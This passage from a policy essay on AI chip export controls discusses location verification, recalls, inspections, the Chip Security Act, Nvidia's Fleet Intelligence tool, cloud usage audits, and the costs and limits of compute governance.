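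Location checks that time a chip's response can fail in several ways. They don't work while servers are in transit or in a warehouse, because a chip must be running and connected to respond. Nvidia can now take chips back if a data center falls behind schedule, according to Faisal, which may shorten their time in storage. Private high-speed lines can make a chip seem closer than it is if the calculation assumes ordinary internet speeds. A smuggler who extracts a chip's secret key could also leave a small device in Malaysia to respond in its place. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by physical quirks in its hardware instead. They identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests.

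A smuggler can also disconnect the chip, in which case the check returns no location. BIS would need a registry of exported chips to know which ones had failed to respond. The owner may say that the chip broke or is waiting for repairs, and a recall could test that claim.

#### Recalls and inspections

In a recall, BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to an American embassy or trade office. If an operator has secretly sold a tenth of its chips, a random sample of just 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.9^30). Data centers already remove chips for repair. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of more than 1,000 Nvidia chips in which the operator replaced about 0.45% a year.

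Visits need more staff and are easier to fake. American prosecutors say that the defendants in the Supermicro case put serial-number stickers on dummy servers, and that one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the identity of everyone present and confirm that the equipment runs. They also note that nuclear inspectors, who relied heavily on inspecting facilities, failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons program before the early 1990s. Inspectors who visit only the data centers on a list will likewise miss hidden ones.

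#### The Chip Security Act

The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Chip Security Act in March 2026, and it is now one of the three bills bound for the defense bill. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's version, which gives the Commerce Secretary up to one year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. If the act passes around the turn of the year, exporters may not have to comply until about the end of 2027.

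The bill does not specify the mechanism. Ping-based location checks are one option, and Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections and company statements as others. Rehman, who is not a lawyer, objects that the inspections only have to be "periodic", so an operator might know when to expect them. This seems a serious weakness after the Supermicro case. If the Commerce Department chose only scheduled inspections or company statements, the law would add little to the checks that smugglers have allegedly already evaded.

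The chip industry has disagreed about whether tracking is possible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could do it. Nvidia did not confirm this. On November 30, it announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its own location tool, Fleet Intelligence.

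That tool covers more than 100,000 chips so far. If all of them were B200s, they would equal about 250,000 H100e, just over 1% of the computing power sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. Nvidia has given no start date for the requirement. Voltgrid News reports that the signed identity checks work only on Blackwell and newer chips, so owners of older chips, such as A100s and H100s, could stay outside the system.

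#### Usage audits and pooled records

Cloud audits need no new hardware, because providers already keep the necessary logs to bill their customers. But the audits lack a legal basis and people to carry them out. BIS has no system for accrediting private auditors, no general rule requires providers to report how much each customer uses, and nobody has built the platform for pooling the records. Avellar and Grunewald propose reports twice a year. A customer could finish a three-month training run well before the first report that mentions it, so the audits would be better for enforcing long-term limits than for stopping a run in progress. To stop a run, the provider would have to track the customer's total use as it grows and warn the authorities as it approaches the threshold.

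### What layered control costs

Each extra control gives somebody more information about customers who have done nothing wrong. Pooled cloud records would be especially sensitive because they would reveal which companies are preparing large models and how fast they are expanding. The pool could hold less information, since providers can count chip-hours without looking at a customer's code or data, and a neutral body could match the totals and report only customers above the threshold. But somebody would still have to hold a list of the world's largest AI projects, which foreign spies would want to steal.

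Nvidia raised a different security objection in August 2025, arguing that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" because hackers could use them too (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips*, 2025). This is a good argument against a remote off switch but a much weaker one against location checks. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Chip Security Act, points out that the bill cannot be read as requiring a kill switch or a mechanism that confines a chip to one area. The chip's owner would control the location software. Nvidia's decision to require its own tool also suggests that the company considers this risk acceptable. Foreign buyers may be harder to convince, and some could choose Chinese chips because they distrust any American tracking.

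Small companies bear a larger burden relative to their size. A cloud provider with a thousand customers needs much the same checking system as one with a million, though a high threshold would spare most small providers. Sellers in the listed countries cannot avoid it so easily. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American server company with a hub in Malaysia. Rudometkin supports stopping smugglers, but he says customers who had already passed his company's checks now face "an entirely new layer of compliance", and he fears "vilifying an entire region".

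Other governments also have to cooperate, and some would lose a lot by doing so. The Dutch company ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China, and it would lose sales for the sake of an American policy if the Netherlands adopted the MATCH Act's limits. If the Netherlands refuses, either China can still buy the equipment or Washington has to put pressure on an ally. China would probably respond as well. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) describes its protest in July, when the three bills moved toward inclusion in the defense bill.

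Staff may be the tightest limit. The Trump administration has asked Congress for $450 million for BIS in the 2027 fiscal year, and Avellar and Grunewald think even this would not fully close the agency's resource gap. The same BIS officials would have to decide on rental licenses, follow up missing chips, read customer reports and investigate front companies. Avellar and Grunewald want private auditors and exporters to do most of the routine work. That would help, but an auditor chosen and paid by the data center has a reason not to look too closely, so BIS would need to check the auditors too.

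These drawbacks are a reason to start with location checks and a law on American rentals. Location checks are cheap and barely affect honest owners, and the law would close what may be the cheapest route left to large Chinese developers. Pooled cloud records intrude more on privacy and matter mainly if governments want to find very large training runs at home. There is little reason to collect them unless a rule depends on the totals they provide.

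### Reasons to do something other than close routes

The case for controlling computing power is much weaker inside a country than at its borders. Most of the harms that domestic AI laws address require few chips. An employer can reject applicants unfairly with a small model, and a fraudster can copy a voice on a home computer. A rule on large rentals of computing power would apply to neither, but it would add paperwork for a laboratory that models the climate. Even some of the gravest uses fall below any practical threshold. Avellar and Grunewald, who favor strong export controls, accept that developing weapons of mass destruction with AI may not require exceptional computing power.

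Thresholds also go out of date. Ansari notes that the computation used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, a threshold set at the size of today's largest training run would be 1/64 the size of the largest run three years later, and many ordinary developers would have crossed it. Officials can raise the threshold, but better training methods let developers reach the same abilities with less computation. So this kind of rule suits only narrow domestic goals. A government might reasonably use it to learn who is training the largest models, but it would do better to address discrimination, fraud or unsafe products by regulating how AI is used.

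A broader objection is that people will always find another route, so governments should spend their effort on resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from misuse. In the diagram, a defense at the point of harm sits on the last link, which every route crosses, including routes that officials have not discovered. Fixing a flaw in a bank's software stops attackers from exploiting it, whether they rented, smuggled or downloaded what they needed. This argument seems right for the banned user, whose earlier links are already almost impossible for governments to close.

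The argument for relying on defenses is less convincing for a large Chinese developer. US officials worry that a stronger Chinese model would improve weapons, espionage and surveillance all at once, and no single point of defense covers all three. Some of the harm would also happen where outsiders have no say. A government that uses AI to watch its own citizens controls both the system and any defenses against it, as with the surveillance system that a consultant built for Mali's intelligence service. Limits on chips can at least make such systems more expensive, though they would hardly affect one that runs small models on local hardware.

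Controls on chips and models can provide some of the time needed to build resilience. Hospitals, water companies and small software projects often need months or years to replace vulnerable systems. If a closed model can find the flaws in those systems, its developer can give the owners access before open-weight models can find them too. Export controls don't supply the staff and money to make the repairs, and the delay protects the owners only if they have both.
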